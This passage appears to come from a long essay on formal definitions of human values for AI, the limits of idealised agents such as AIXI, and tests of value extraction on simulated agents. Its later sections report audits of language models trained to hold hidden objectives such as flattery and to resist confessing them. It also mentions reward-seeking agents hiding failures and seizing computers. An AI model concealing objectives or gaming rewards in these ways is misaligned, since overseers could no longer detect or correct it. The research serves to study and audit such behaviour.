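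The reader who asked about the change also objected that the people in the chain may live in very unlikely futures, which an AI wouldn't need to understand to gain power. Christiano replied that the chain should consist of people much like those who will actually exist. Ideally, they would only have to tell the AI what they wanted next, without learning that they were hypothetical. If the AI couldn't give them what they wanted, it would consider a different action today. But Christiano had no clear solution to the problem that someone in the chain might come to regret a past event and keep quiet about it, because admitting it could mean that their world never comes about.

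Christiano gave up exactness to get a goal that an AI might be able to use. The 2012 version was supposed to be fully precise, but he and his colleagues do not claim that the new one is. They leave open, for example, how to combine the choices of people in uncertain futures and what it means to ask an AI about actions it won't take.

### Orthogonal's plan

Orthogonal, the group behind QACI, kept the exact definition. In 2023 it planned to write a goal entirely in mathematics and then design an AI that takes the goal as input and pursues it. An oracle with unlimited computing power should act well when given the goal, and a real AI should be able to reason about the goal well enough to act acceptably. The group wanted a mathematical goal because it should keep its meaning through ontological crises, when learning changes the AI's basic concepts of the world.

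The group later changed QACI to score actions instead of worlds, which makes it more useful to a weaker AI. Such an AI might find that its best available action is to print advice for humans, which wouldn't require transforming the world.

One reader objected that morality depends on fuzzy recognition of patterns and can't be reduced to simple mathematics. This would be a good objection to a formula that listed what is right, but QACI relies on the answer of a person, who can use fuzzy judgement. Another reader wanted the group to try its methods on easier problems first, such as making an AI that maximises the amount of diamond. The group replied that this problem is harder, because a file of data is easier to pick out than diamond, which is difficult to define in a way that survives changes in physics.

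The larger gap is that the plan sets out what the AI should do with its goal but includes no design for the AI. AIXI with a utility function in place of rewards would take a goal as input, but it can't run, and logical induction is too slow to supply a real machine's beliefs. The plan's author expected it to fail in most possible futures, but thought it was still the best chance available.

### Systems whose goals come from training

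No publicly known AI system of 2025 or 2026 takes a definition like Ku's or QACI as its goal. The closest are theorem-proving programs, which take a formal statement as input and search for a proof that a computer can check. But no comparable check can confirm what a simulated person would conclude after a thousand years.

Today's leading systems are large neural networks, and training adjusts their internal numbers to make behaviour that scores well more likely. The network has no place where a developer can insert a utility function. A developer could include QACI's formula in the system's instructions, but whether the system pursued it would depend on how it had learned to respond to instructions.

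Training on the formula directly would require a score for each attempt, which nobody can calculate. The developer would have to use estimates, such as ratings from people who have thought for a few minutes. An AI with the formula as its goal would treat these ratings as evidence about that goal. If raters preferred a city in the valley, it might become 70% sure that its goal favoured the city, and still compromise. A network that has learned to produce whatever raters like would build the city, and would have no reason to find out what the raters would think after longer reflection. The argument that an AI can pursue a goal it can't calculate therefore doesn't apply to a trained system unless training has given it that goal.

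Christiano's 2021 definition suits trained systems better, because it needs only honest answers from a network that makes good predictions. But training a network to answer honestly is an unsolved problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If people can judge every training case correctly, a network that learns to report whether the diamond is there gives the same answers in training as one that learns to report what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ once someone tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to train the first kind of network and found counterexamples to most of them. The approaches they thought most promising were still too vague to test.

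## Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide a limited system

No trained system takes a definition like Ku's as its goal, but such a definition might still show engineers what the systems they can build should do. Computer chess is the main precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. He also argued, wrongly, that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, but that a chess position doesn't determine the next move.

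In *Programming a computer for playing chess* (1950), Claude Shannon described the complete search that makes perfect chess possible in principle, which Poe had missed. Shannon also proposed a practical version that looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, mainly by counting pieces. It took another 47 years and several new ideas for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

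Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* argues more generally that if nobody could write a program to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, the obstacle is confusion about what the program should do, not a lack of computing power. For example, a programmer might build a chess program around a function called "ideal goodness of a move". The board display and the rules are easy to write, but when the programmer has to fill in the function, the phrase doesn't specify how to calculate it. Trying to write the program for an unlimited computer exposes this gap without years of work on making it fast.

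This is a good argument for checking whether a goal is well defined, but it is weaker as a claim about how people make progress. A member of AIXI Labs, a group that studies AIXI for safety reasons, concedes that engineers usually build new capabilities before anyone can explain them.

*Unbounded analysis* also describes two ways the method can go wrong. First, a researcher can hide the difficulty in a symbol. For example, nobody knows how an ideal agent should reason about dropping an anvil on its own head, and adding a term for "effects on the agent itself" to its formula doesn't help unless we can calculate that term. Second, a researcher can make an assumption that removes the difficulty. An agent that wants to build a trustworthy successor could simulate it exactly, but only if the agent is larger than the successor, so this approach doesn't show how an agent could build a trustworthy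 successor more powerful than itself.

MetaEthical.AI avoids the first mistake if, as Ku reports, every procedure is defined. It is more likely to make the second, because it starts from a brain's responses to every possible input. A limited system would have to infer someone's values from some conversations and perhaps a blurry brain scan. By assuming a complete model, Ku may leave out the part of the problem that such a system most needs help with.

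### A better estimate that gives a worse answer

Shannon's shortened search is useful because looking further ahead usually leads to better moves, which anyone can check by playing games. But a program that looks one move ahead and counts pieces will take a defended pawn with its queen, because it counts the 1 point it gains for the pawn but not the 9 points it loses when the queen is recaptured. Shannon realised that scoring a position halfway through an exchange is misleading.

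A value definition based on Kolmogorov complexity can mislead in a similar way, and there are no games to reveal the error. Suppose an AI should pursue either goal A or goal B, depending on which reading of a person's brain has the shorter program. The shortest possible programs are 100 bits long for A and 90 for B, so the definition favours B. But the AI can compare only the shortest programs it has found so far.

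| Rounds of search | Shortest found for A | Shortest found for B | Goal favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 280 bits | B |
| 1 million | 100 bits | 280 bits | A |
| 10^40 | 100 bits | 90 bits | B |

After a million rounds, the AI's estimate for A is exactly right and its estimate for B is no worse than before. Yet it has switched from the right goal to the wrong one, and it won't switch back until round 10^40, which it may never reach. An AI with a thousandth of the computing power would, by luck, have done better.

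The AI also can't find out how long to wait, because a program that could always give a round by which the last switch has happened would make the definition computable. The same is true of Kolmogorov complexity.

Even tiny programs can run for an enormous number of steps before stopping. If a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with two symbols and five internal states starts on a blank tape and eventually stops, it does so within 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) before it stops.

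The AI could treat its current answer as uncertain and record how often its earlier answers changed. If only 1% of them changed between the millionth round and the billionth, it might become confident. But its records would include only the changes that happened early enough for it to see.

### Approximations that never agree

Critics object that the universal prior depends on a choice of programming language and that nobody can compute it. Supporters usually reply to the first objection that predictions based on different languages almost certainly converge as evidence accumulates. They reply to the second that we can use computable approximations, but these approximations need not converge.

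One predictor might always give a 90% chance that the next digit will repeat the last one, while another always gives a 90% chance that it will change. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the first is wrong every time and the second does very well. Their predictions never converge, even though both are based on the same evidence.

A better predictor would detect the alternation, but another sequence would defeat it too. To build that sequence, we find the digit to which the predictor assigns the higher probability, write down the other one, and repeat. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this construction to show that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. A different predictor may learn that sequence easily. The exact universal prior avoids this failure because no program can calculate its predictions, so no program can write down the sequence that would defeat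 it.

We could make the approximations converge by requiring them all to rule out the same patterns, but the universal prior was attractive because it ruled out no computable pattern. Alternatively, an agent might have the universal prior as its real beliefs and use an approximation only for calculation. It is unclear what would make this true of a physical machine, since all of its behaviour comes from a program it can run.

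Value definitions are in a worse position than predictions. As the smoker example showed, exact definitions in different languages can disagree forever, so convergence isn't guaranteed even without approximation.

### When the ideal differs from everything that approaches it

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) uses "approximation" to mean an inexact description of a real system and "idealisation" to mean a second system that resembles the real one. For a stone falling through thin air, "speed equals gravity times time" is an approximation, while a stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation.

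We can't always turn an approximation into an idealisation by going to the limit. Suppose we stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction, making a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. Someone who studied only the cylinder would get the ratio wrong for the ellipsoid, however long it was.

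Sometimes there is no limiting system. As a sphere grows without bound, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 0. But no infinite sphere exists, because every point on a sphere is a finite distance from its centre.

AIXI may be like the cylinder. However powerful a real agent becomes, it can still damage its own computer, and it may still gain from having a bigger one. AIXI has no computer to damage and would gain nothing from extra computing power. Someone who studied only AIXI could therefore miss one of a real agent's reasons for seizing computers, unless the benefit of extra computing power shrinks to nothing as agents become more powerful.

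Wyeth and Hutter favour the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which they think suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI. But they consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

The choice of ideal can matter more than whether the ideal is computable. In Shannon's full search, all the moves in a lost position are equally bad, because the program assumes a perfect opponent. A good human player in that position sets a trap. The chess engine LeelaPieceOdds is designed to beat people even when it starts without one of its pieces, which would be hopeless against perfect play. AIXI would set traps too, because it averages over many possible opponents, some of whom make mistakes. So AIXI is the better guide for a player who is losing, even though perfect chess is computable and AIXI isn't.

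Norton's distinction also applies to people's values. Suppose we could see what Christiano's simulated person would conclude after ten years of reflection, after a hundred, and so on. The conclusions might settle down, in which case the result of a shorter reflection could approximate the final conclusion. But they might keep changing forever, like a growing sphere, leaving nothing final to approximate.

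### The second best

Moving closer to an ideal in one respect can make the overall result worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a theorem about this in 1956. Daoust's *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (2024) illustrates it with apples, bananas and cherries, each of which adds more to someone's welfare when combined with the others. Given a limited supply, the best allocation has equal amounts of bananas and cherries and gives a welfare of about 1.218.

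Daoust then adds an obstacle that makes one of the ideal trade-offs impossible. Keeping bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal, now gives a welfare of about 1.097. The best allocation still available has about 1.5 times as many cherries as bananas and gives 1.108.

The loss could be much larger for an AI with an incomplete estimate of people's values. Suppose people care equally about health and privacy, but the AI's estimate leaves out privacy. If the AI optimises for its estimate weakly, people get 6 units of health and 9 of privacy. If it optimises as hard as AIXI would, they get 10 units of health and no privacy. Optimising more like the ideal agent therefore reduces the total from 15 to 10.

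Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, argues that the theorem shows less about ideals than people suppose. The theorem concerns the ratios between quantities, and applies when the value of one quantity depends on the others. If the things that matter in themselves contribute to the total independently, and more of each is always better, Schwarz thinks the best achievable state may well be the one closest to the ideal. Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, also denies that the theorem refutes aiming at ideals in general, but holds that people who do so must study how the causes interact.

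Schwarz's measure ranks the two AIs correctly. If a perfect AI would provide 9 units of health and 8 of privacy, the half-hearted AI comes much closer to this than the other does. But making the comparison requires already knowing that privacy matters, and the AI's estimate had left privacy out.

### Measuring distance from an ideal

In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) defends ideals of rationality by measuring how far people's beliefs fall short of them. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.6. The two should add up to 1, and the nearest pair that does is 0.55 and 0.45. To measure each pair's error, we assign 1 to whatever happens and 0 to the alternative, then add up the squared differences between these values and the probabilities.

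| | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the weather turns out to be. With it, the person also avoids sure losses on bets, like those of the reasoner who priced a program's two possible outputs at $1.30 in total.

In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek explains Staffel's result that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some adjustment towards coherence is guaranteed to bring both benefits. Konek thinks the strategy needs a small change. The result is still an answer to sceptics about ideals, because the person can improve without knowing whether it will rain.

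Staffel also shows that the many measures of distance from coherence can rank people differently. Suppose one person is off by 0.1 on each of five questions and another is off by 0.4 on a single question. The second is closer to coherence if we add up the errors (0.4 against 0.5), but the first is closer if we add up the squared errors (0.05 against 0.16). Babic argues that learning something new can make an incoherent person less coherent, so whether one person counts as more rational than another can depend on luck.

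Other researchers adopt a standard that a limited system can meet. A system has bounded optimality if its program is the best one its machine can run. Suppose a chess computer that must play quickly wins 40% of its games when it searches two moves ahead and 70% when it searches six, but only 10% when it searches twelve, because it keeps running out of time. The six-move search is optimal for this machine, even though the twelve-move search is more like Shannon's ideal.

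Resource rationality applies much the same idea to the mind. Someone choosing a sandwich should stop thinking once a better choice would no longer justify the effort. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly holds that we should consider people's limited abilities and the resources that thinking uses when we judge whether they are rational.

These standards still require a definition of good results. Win rates show which program suits the chess computer. For an AI whose proper goal is B, the equivalent is how well each program serves B. Engineers who can't tell whether the goal is A or B can't measure that, but they can still rule out programs that would do badly under both.

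### What "closer" would mean for values

An AI's estimate of people's values could be closer to the exact definition in two senses. Its intermediate numbers, such as program lengths, could be more accurate, or the actions it recommends could score higher by the definition. The late switch from A to B shows that more accurate numbers don't guarantee higher-scoring actions. We care about the actions' scores, but only someone who knew what the definition favoured could measure them.

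Staffel's result suggests looking for an improvement that is guaranteed to help whatever the right answer is. Making an inconsistent estimate consistent can fail to help, even though it looks like such an improvement. Suppose people truly prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. The AI's estimate gets the first two comparisons right but ranks C above A, so the estimated preferences form a cycle. The AI can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three comparisons.

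| Comparison reversed | Resulting order | Comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | 0 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 2 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 2 |

The AI started with one mistake. Two of the three repairs make its preferences consistent but leave it with two mistakes. A repair chosen at random would leave it with 4/3 mistakes on average. Consistency would still stop others from exploiting the AI through a cycle of trades, but the AI might serve people worse than before.

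The AI could choose a repair using evidence from people, who might say that they prefer A to C or act as if they did. But it would then need some account of when people's words and choices reveal their values, which raises the disputes about bias and charity again. A chess engineer doesn't face this problem, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

### Whether powerful agents approach AIXI

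An ideal can also be useful as a forecast, even if nobody wants to build it. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit launched in 2026, uses AIXI this way. Its core team is Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. The group believes agents that keep learning from rewards over long periods approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It plans to study dangers and safety measures in variants of AIXI, then test the most promising ideas on agents built from large language models. It doesn't want developers to make language models more like AIXI, and a member said that, if anything, it would argue against this.

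Textbook theories of learning from reward usually assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, so they can't describe irreversible disasters. One reason for studying AIXI is that its hypotheses include environments with permanent traps. This lets researchers at least ask how a safe agent should learn when it might not recover from a single mistake.

Genewein and colleagues give some theoretical support for the forecast. They argue that training a large model to predict text from across the internet can be seen as a limited version of universal prediction, which is half of what AIXI does. The other half is planning, so adding explicit planning would bring the model closer to AIXI. They describe these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive. Algorithms that approximate AIXI by brute force improve with more computing power, but they need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady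 gains.

AIXI Labs itself says the claim that agents approach AIXI needs to be more rigorous, and it isn't sure what path they would take or how close they would get. Ebtekar is still examining whether universal prediction is the right ideal. Wyeth provisionally takes the more modest view that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That view could be right even if no real agent comes close to AIXI.

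A critic of the announcement argued that AIXI solves a different problem from the one advanced AI has to solve. Developers use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want, whereas in AIXI's problem reward is the thing to maximise and need not convey what anybody wants. The critic was therefore not surprised that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agents would ignore the intended meaning of their rewards.

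The critic added that developers' need for a working reward signal shapes the systems they build. Developers mostly train models on human text and then reward them for separate tasks, partly because people can judge a short task fairly easily and the resulting behaviour is fairly predictable. If reward stopped working as a signal on longer tasks, developers would have a reason to avoid them. Real systems might then become more powerful without becoming much like AIXI.

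This depends on developers noticing the failure, and an agent good at getting rewards might hide it. There is also pressure in the other direction. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* points out that although today's systems don't receive rewards throughout their lives, AI companies want them to work on longer tasks and keep learning as they go.

The critic would prefer to start from assistance games, in which an agent is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's behaviour as evidence. The critic suggested that AIXI's supporters could answer the objection by describing a series of agents that starts with today's kind of training and gradually moves to longer tasks. Each agent would have to be better than the last at working out and doing what people want, until the final one ignored their signals as AIXI does. Such a series would show how developers who reward only helpful behaviour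 could still end up with an agent like AIXI.

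## Testing value extraction on simulated agents with known values

A procedure that extracts people's values has no equivalent of a chess program's win rate, because nobody has an independent record of what a person values. Experimenters can get around this by practising on artificial agents:

1. The experimenter chooses a utility function and builds an agent that pursues it, perhaps with some deliberate flaws.
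2. The extraction procedure receives a record of the agent's behaviour, or its inner workings with no labels on them.
3. The experimenter compares the procedure's answer with the original utility function.

### Scoring the answer

Comparing the extracted utilities with the true ones is difficult because different utility functions can lead to the same choices. Suppose the true utilities of a warm, a mild and a cold room are 2, 1 and 0. An answer of 7, 5 and 3 is perfect because it ranks every outcome and gamble the same way. Yet its numbers are further from the true ones than 0, 1 and 2, which reverse the agent's preferences.

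*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) solves this by standardising both functions before measuring the distance between them. For a single choice, a simple version subtracts each function's average from its numbers, rescales them so that their squares add up to 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two functions. The result runs from 0 for the same preferences to 1 for opposite ones.

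| Extracted utilities (warm, mild, cold) | Plain distance from 2, 1, 0 | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

When an agent makes a series of choices, the standardising step must also remove rewards that cancel out over time, such as a bonus now and an equivalent penalty later. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the distance between the extracted function and the true one is small, someone who pursues the extracted function will lose little even in the worst case, and that if the distance is large, they could lose a lot.

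Another way to score an answer is to let an ideal planner pursue the extracted function and measure how much true utility it collects. This score is easier to interpret, but it depends on the test world. An answer of 7, 3 and 5 gets a perfect score wherever a warm room is available, even though it ranks the other two rooms in the wrong order. The failure of Kosoy's conjecture showed that an agent's behaviour may reveal nothing about the value of outcomes it always avoids, so the test should include options the agent never had.

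### A corridor with soup and a doughnut

A grid world is a simulated world of cells through which an agent moves one step at a time. One example is a corridor of nine cells, with a doughnut in cell 1 and soup in cell 9. The experimenter decides that the soup is worth 10 to the agent and the doughnut 6, and that each step of delay should reduce a reward by 10%. A patient agent plans accordingly. An impatient agent has the same utilities but undervalues the future, halving a reward for each step of delay.

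| Starting cell | Patient agent: doughnut or soup | Impatient agent: doughnut or soup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.40 or 4.78, takes doughnut | 3.00 or 0.08, takes doughnut |
| 3 | 4.86 or 5.31, takes soup | 1.50 or 0.16, takes doughnut |
| 4 | 4.37 or 5.90, takes soup | 0.75 or 0.31, takes doughnut |
| 5 | 3.94 or 6.56, takes soup | 0.38 or 0.63, takes soup |

From cells 6, 7 and 8, both agents take the soup.

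The extraction procedure uses only these choices and assumes that every agent discounts by 10% a step. From cell 2, where the soup is six steps further away than the doughnut, the patient agent chooses the doughnut, so the soup must be worth less than 1.88 times as much. From cell 3, it chooses the soup, so the soup must be worth more than 1.52 times as much as the doughnut. The true ratio of 1.67 lies between these limits. For the impatient agent, the same reasoning gives a ratio between 1 and 1.23, which is wrong.

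An AI then uses these answers to choose between a certain doughnut and a 70% chance of soup, both available immediately. The gamble has the higher true expected utility, 7 against 6. The AI takes the gamble for the patient agent, because 0.7 × 1.52 is more than 1, but it picks the doughnut for the impatient agent, because 0.7 × 1.23 is only 0.86.

Watching the impatient agent in more corridors would not correct the mistake. In corridors, it behaves exactly like a patient agent that values the soup at 6.5, since neither will walk one extra step for soup. Offering both agents the gamble would distinguish them, because only the impatient agent would take it.

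The impatient agent may just care less about later meals, in which case the procedure made no mistake. Nothing in the agent's program rules this out. Its discount is only a number, which counts as a flaw because the experimenter decided so. A fair test of Ku's program would build the difference between a flaw and a preference into the agent, for example by giving it a higher-order standard against discounting by more than 10% a step.

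### Experiments with biased agents

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied hyperbolic discounting, a more human kind of impatience. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. It therefore plans to wait for the $110, then abandons that plan on day 30 and takes the $100.

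In Evans and colleagues' grid world, a naive agent sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The inference program uses Bayes' theorem to find which of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error best explain an agent's path.

In one case the agent bought doughnuts on two trips and took the longer route to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, while a version that did not allow for changes of mind inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judgement instead of with a planted utility function. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the café. The program and the people roughly agreed, but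 both could have been wrong.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues chose their simulated agents' values themselves. They generated random 14-by-14 grid worlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The agents were an optimal planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each that sometimes took worse actions. The biases included hyperbolic discounting, planning only a few steps ahead, and misjudging the chance that a move would go wrong.

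Some of the methods assumed a particular kind of agent. Others trained a neural network to imitate how the agent turned rewards into actions, then worked backwards from the agent's actions to its rewards. Each method's score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an ideal planner collects by pursuing the inferred rewards.

| Simulated agent | Exact planner, assumes optimal agent | Network, assumes optimal agent | Network, assumes noisy agent | Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | Network, learns biases and rewards together |
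|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Short-sighted | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Noisy, otherwise optimal | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy, naive discounter | 47.7 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 12 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the exact planner scored at least 87% for every agent without noise, even when its assumption was false. The network's planning errors usually lowered scores more than the false assumption did. The test worlds partly explain the high scores, because an AI that correctly identifies the best square can go there and stay, whatever values it infers for the other six.

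For the results in the last column, the network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner. Without this training, the average score fell to 2.6%, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, for the standard models of behaviour, any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a standardised distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

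Suppose an agent discounts future rewards by 10% a step and is indifferent between room A and room B. A procedure that assumes a rate of 11% has to find rewards that explain this indifference. One candidate gives a reward of 890 for entering B and a penalty of 110 for every further step spent there. At 11%, the penalties have a present value of 890 and cancel the reward, so the candidate fits. At the agent's true rate, they add up to 990. An AI that adopts these rewards and plans at the true rate will therefore avoid room B, because it will assign entering B a net value of −100.

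This is a worst case. A procedure that favours simple rewards would probably not propose such an odd scheme, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the result, as long as the true one is kept. They also note that misjudging how noisy an agent is does not cause this problem in the standard models. Their longer work *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors and more accurate models caused smaller ones.

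Even a correct model may not be enough for agents like those of Evans and colleagues. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for it.

### Objectives trained into language models

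Nobody can write a utility function directly into a language model, so experimenters train an objective or habit into it and ask investigators to identify it. In 2025, Marks and others trained a model to exploit the biases of the systems used to score AI answers. Three of four human teams found the objective.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, automated the game. They trained each copy of a language model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned from documents describing the behaviour and others from conversations demonstrating it. Each copy was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

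With ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the models continue many different raw texts. It worked mainly on the models trained on documents, where the success rate was between 82% and 87%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool added more than about two percentage points. A more capable investigator might do better, but much of the best tool's success came from asking the models for text in the format they had learned from.

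Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the effect of the training method from that of the behaviour's strength. They trained small models to have harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and adjusted the training so that different versions showed a habit about equally often. One tool, which answers questions about a model's internal activity, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

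A perfect score on one kind of planted objective proves little about other kinds. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), a search of models' internals ranked the right feature first in all six runs, for objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert. But the experimenters had added each objective separately, and the comparison models lacked it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking that test models keep their general abilities and still produce natural-looking output.

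Investigators also need to test models with nothing planted in them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind most of AuditBench, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives.

A model's internals and its behaviour can also suggest different values. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked language models to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid. In 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, a simple readout of the model's internal activity identified the best move, but the model chose a worse one. A procedure that used only the moves might infer that the model did not value reaching the goal.

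The readout may not have found the model's preferences. Luo and colleagues trained it on the correct values of moves, so it could find information about those values whether or not the model used them as preferences. Pushing the model's activity in the direction of the readout had limited and inconsistent effects on its choices. A second method, based on how the activity naturally changes when the value of an action changes, influenced the choices more reliably.

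### What passes and failures are worth

A definition meant for every agent should work on a simple one. In the corridor, the procedure had all the data and computing power it needed, but its assumption about discounting was wrong, and testing it on a more complicated agent would not make that assumption true.

Ku has a better excuse than most, because MetaEthical.AI is meant for adult human brains. With an agent as small as the four-cell brain, a failure might come from the programming language rather than from Ku's criteria. A good test agent for Ku's program must be complicated enough to compress, but simple enough for people to agree about what it wants.

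A pass is weaker evidence, because the agent and the procedure may share a format for values. If an experimenter writes an agent as a list of utilities plus a planner, a procedure that looks for that structure has a good chance of finding it. Human brains may not have that structure. The test would be harder if someone who did not know the procedure built the agents, or if the agents learned their behaviour through training instead of having a utility function written into them.

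Kosoy argued that success in simple cases is much stronger evidence for a utility function we have principled reasons to believe is correct than for an AI built on heuristics. Someone could use a powerful mathematical AI to compare simple, precisely described scenarios according to the extracted function, and check whether the comparisons make sense. A principled definition applies the same formula to simple and complicated cases, so a success supports the formula itself, whereas heuristics may pass for reasons that have nothing to do with harder cases. Kosoy conceded that a function could pass in simple scenarios and still go wrong in many ways elsewhere.

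The argument is convincing for mistakes that a simple agent can reveal, such as a reversed sign or a missing ranking of gambles. But some difficulties appear only in agents with internal conflicts. Christiano suggested a committee as a test case. Kosoy showed that if the members always choose a policy that cannot be made better for one member without making it worse for another, their choices maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, and a procedure could recover that sum. Christiano replied that real committees rarely reach such efficient compromises. An experimenter could easily build a badly run committee from members with known values, but there would be no agreed answer to what the committee as a whole wants.

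### Testing code that no computer can run

A procedure that uses Kolmogorov complexity cannot run in full even on the corridor, but testers can still learn something by using a small world. An agent in the corridor goes left or right from each of seven cells, so it has only 2^7 = 128 possible patterns of behaviour, and a tester could check the procedure's answer for each one. Oesterheld's cellular automata would also suit such tests.

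Limits on program length and running time make the search for short programs finite. There are about 2.1 million programs of up to 20 bits, and running each for 10,000 steps takes at most 21 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes. The tester can then raise the limits or change the programming language. If the extracted values keep changing, the definition is unstable at that scale. Even if they don't, a longer or slower program might still change them.

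For the smallest machines, such as five-state Turing machines, the time limit can be exact, because mathematicians know the longest any of them can run before stopping.

Another option is to replace the uncomputable parts. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes an ideal method for judging whether something is an agent with a goal or a device that merely reacts. The method uses universal priors over both goals and devices, and for goals it amounts to running AIXI in reverse. The paper's grid-world test replaces these priors with four possible goals, each a coloured balloon, and a class of devices that respond only to their last move and the cell in front of them.

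Suppose an object takes ten steps in a straight line through empty cells towards the red balloon. Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the hypothesis that it wants the red balloon gives this path a probability of 1/11, or 1/44 after dividing by the number of goals, which is four. The devices give it 1/286. If agents and devices were equally likely at the start, the object is now at least about 87% likely to be an agent. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues found that agents explained some paths better and devices explained others better. These results support the general method but do not show how it would behave with the universal priors put back.

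Proofs can cover infinitely many agents at once. In their work on misspecification, Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent is noisily rational in the standard way, and the procedure correctly models the agent and its environment, the inferred rewards rank all policies in the same order as the true rewards.

Researchers have done little testing of the definitions themselves on simulated agents with known values. Ku has automated tests for some of the procedures in MetaEthical.AI, but has not reported a test of the whole program on an agent with planted values. Ku thought a testing framework with stubs, which replace a procedure with a fixed answer, might help considerably. QACI and Christiano's 2012 definition rely on a person's answer, so they would need a different test, such as hiding a file and a known answer in a small simulated world and checking whether the search finds them. Nobody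 appears to have published such a test.

Kosoy worked through a small case on paper for an early relative of COSI's method of inferring goals. The agent wants to take whichever pill works, but starts out 90% sure that the homeopathic one does. It learns the result of a medical trial but doesn't always have time to work out what the result implies, so it usually takes the homeopathic pill. Kosoy argued that the method would still recover a preference for the pill that works, because the method gives most weight to situations where the agent has time to think. Nobody has reported running the method on this agent.

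## Specification error in formally verified systems

Tests on simulated agents cover only the agents somebody builds, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Software engineers have proved properties of real programs for decades, and their experience shows which mistakes remain after a proof.

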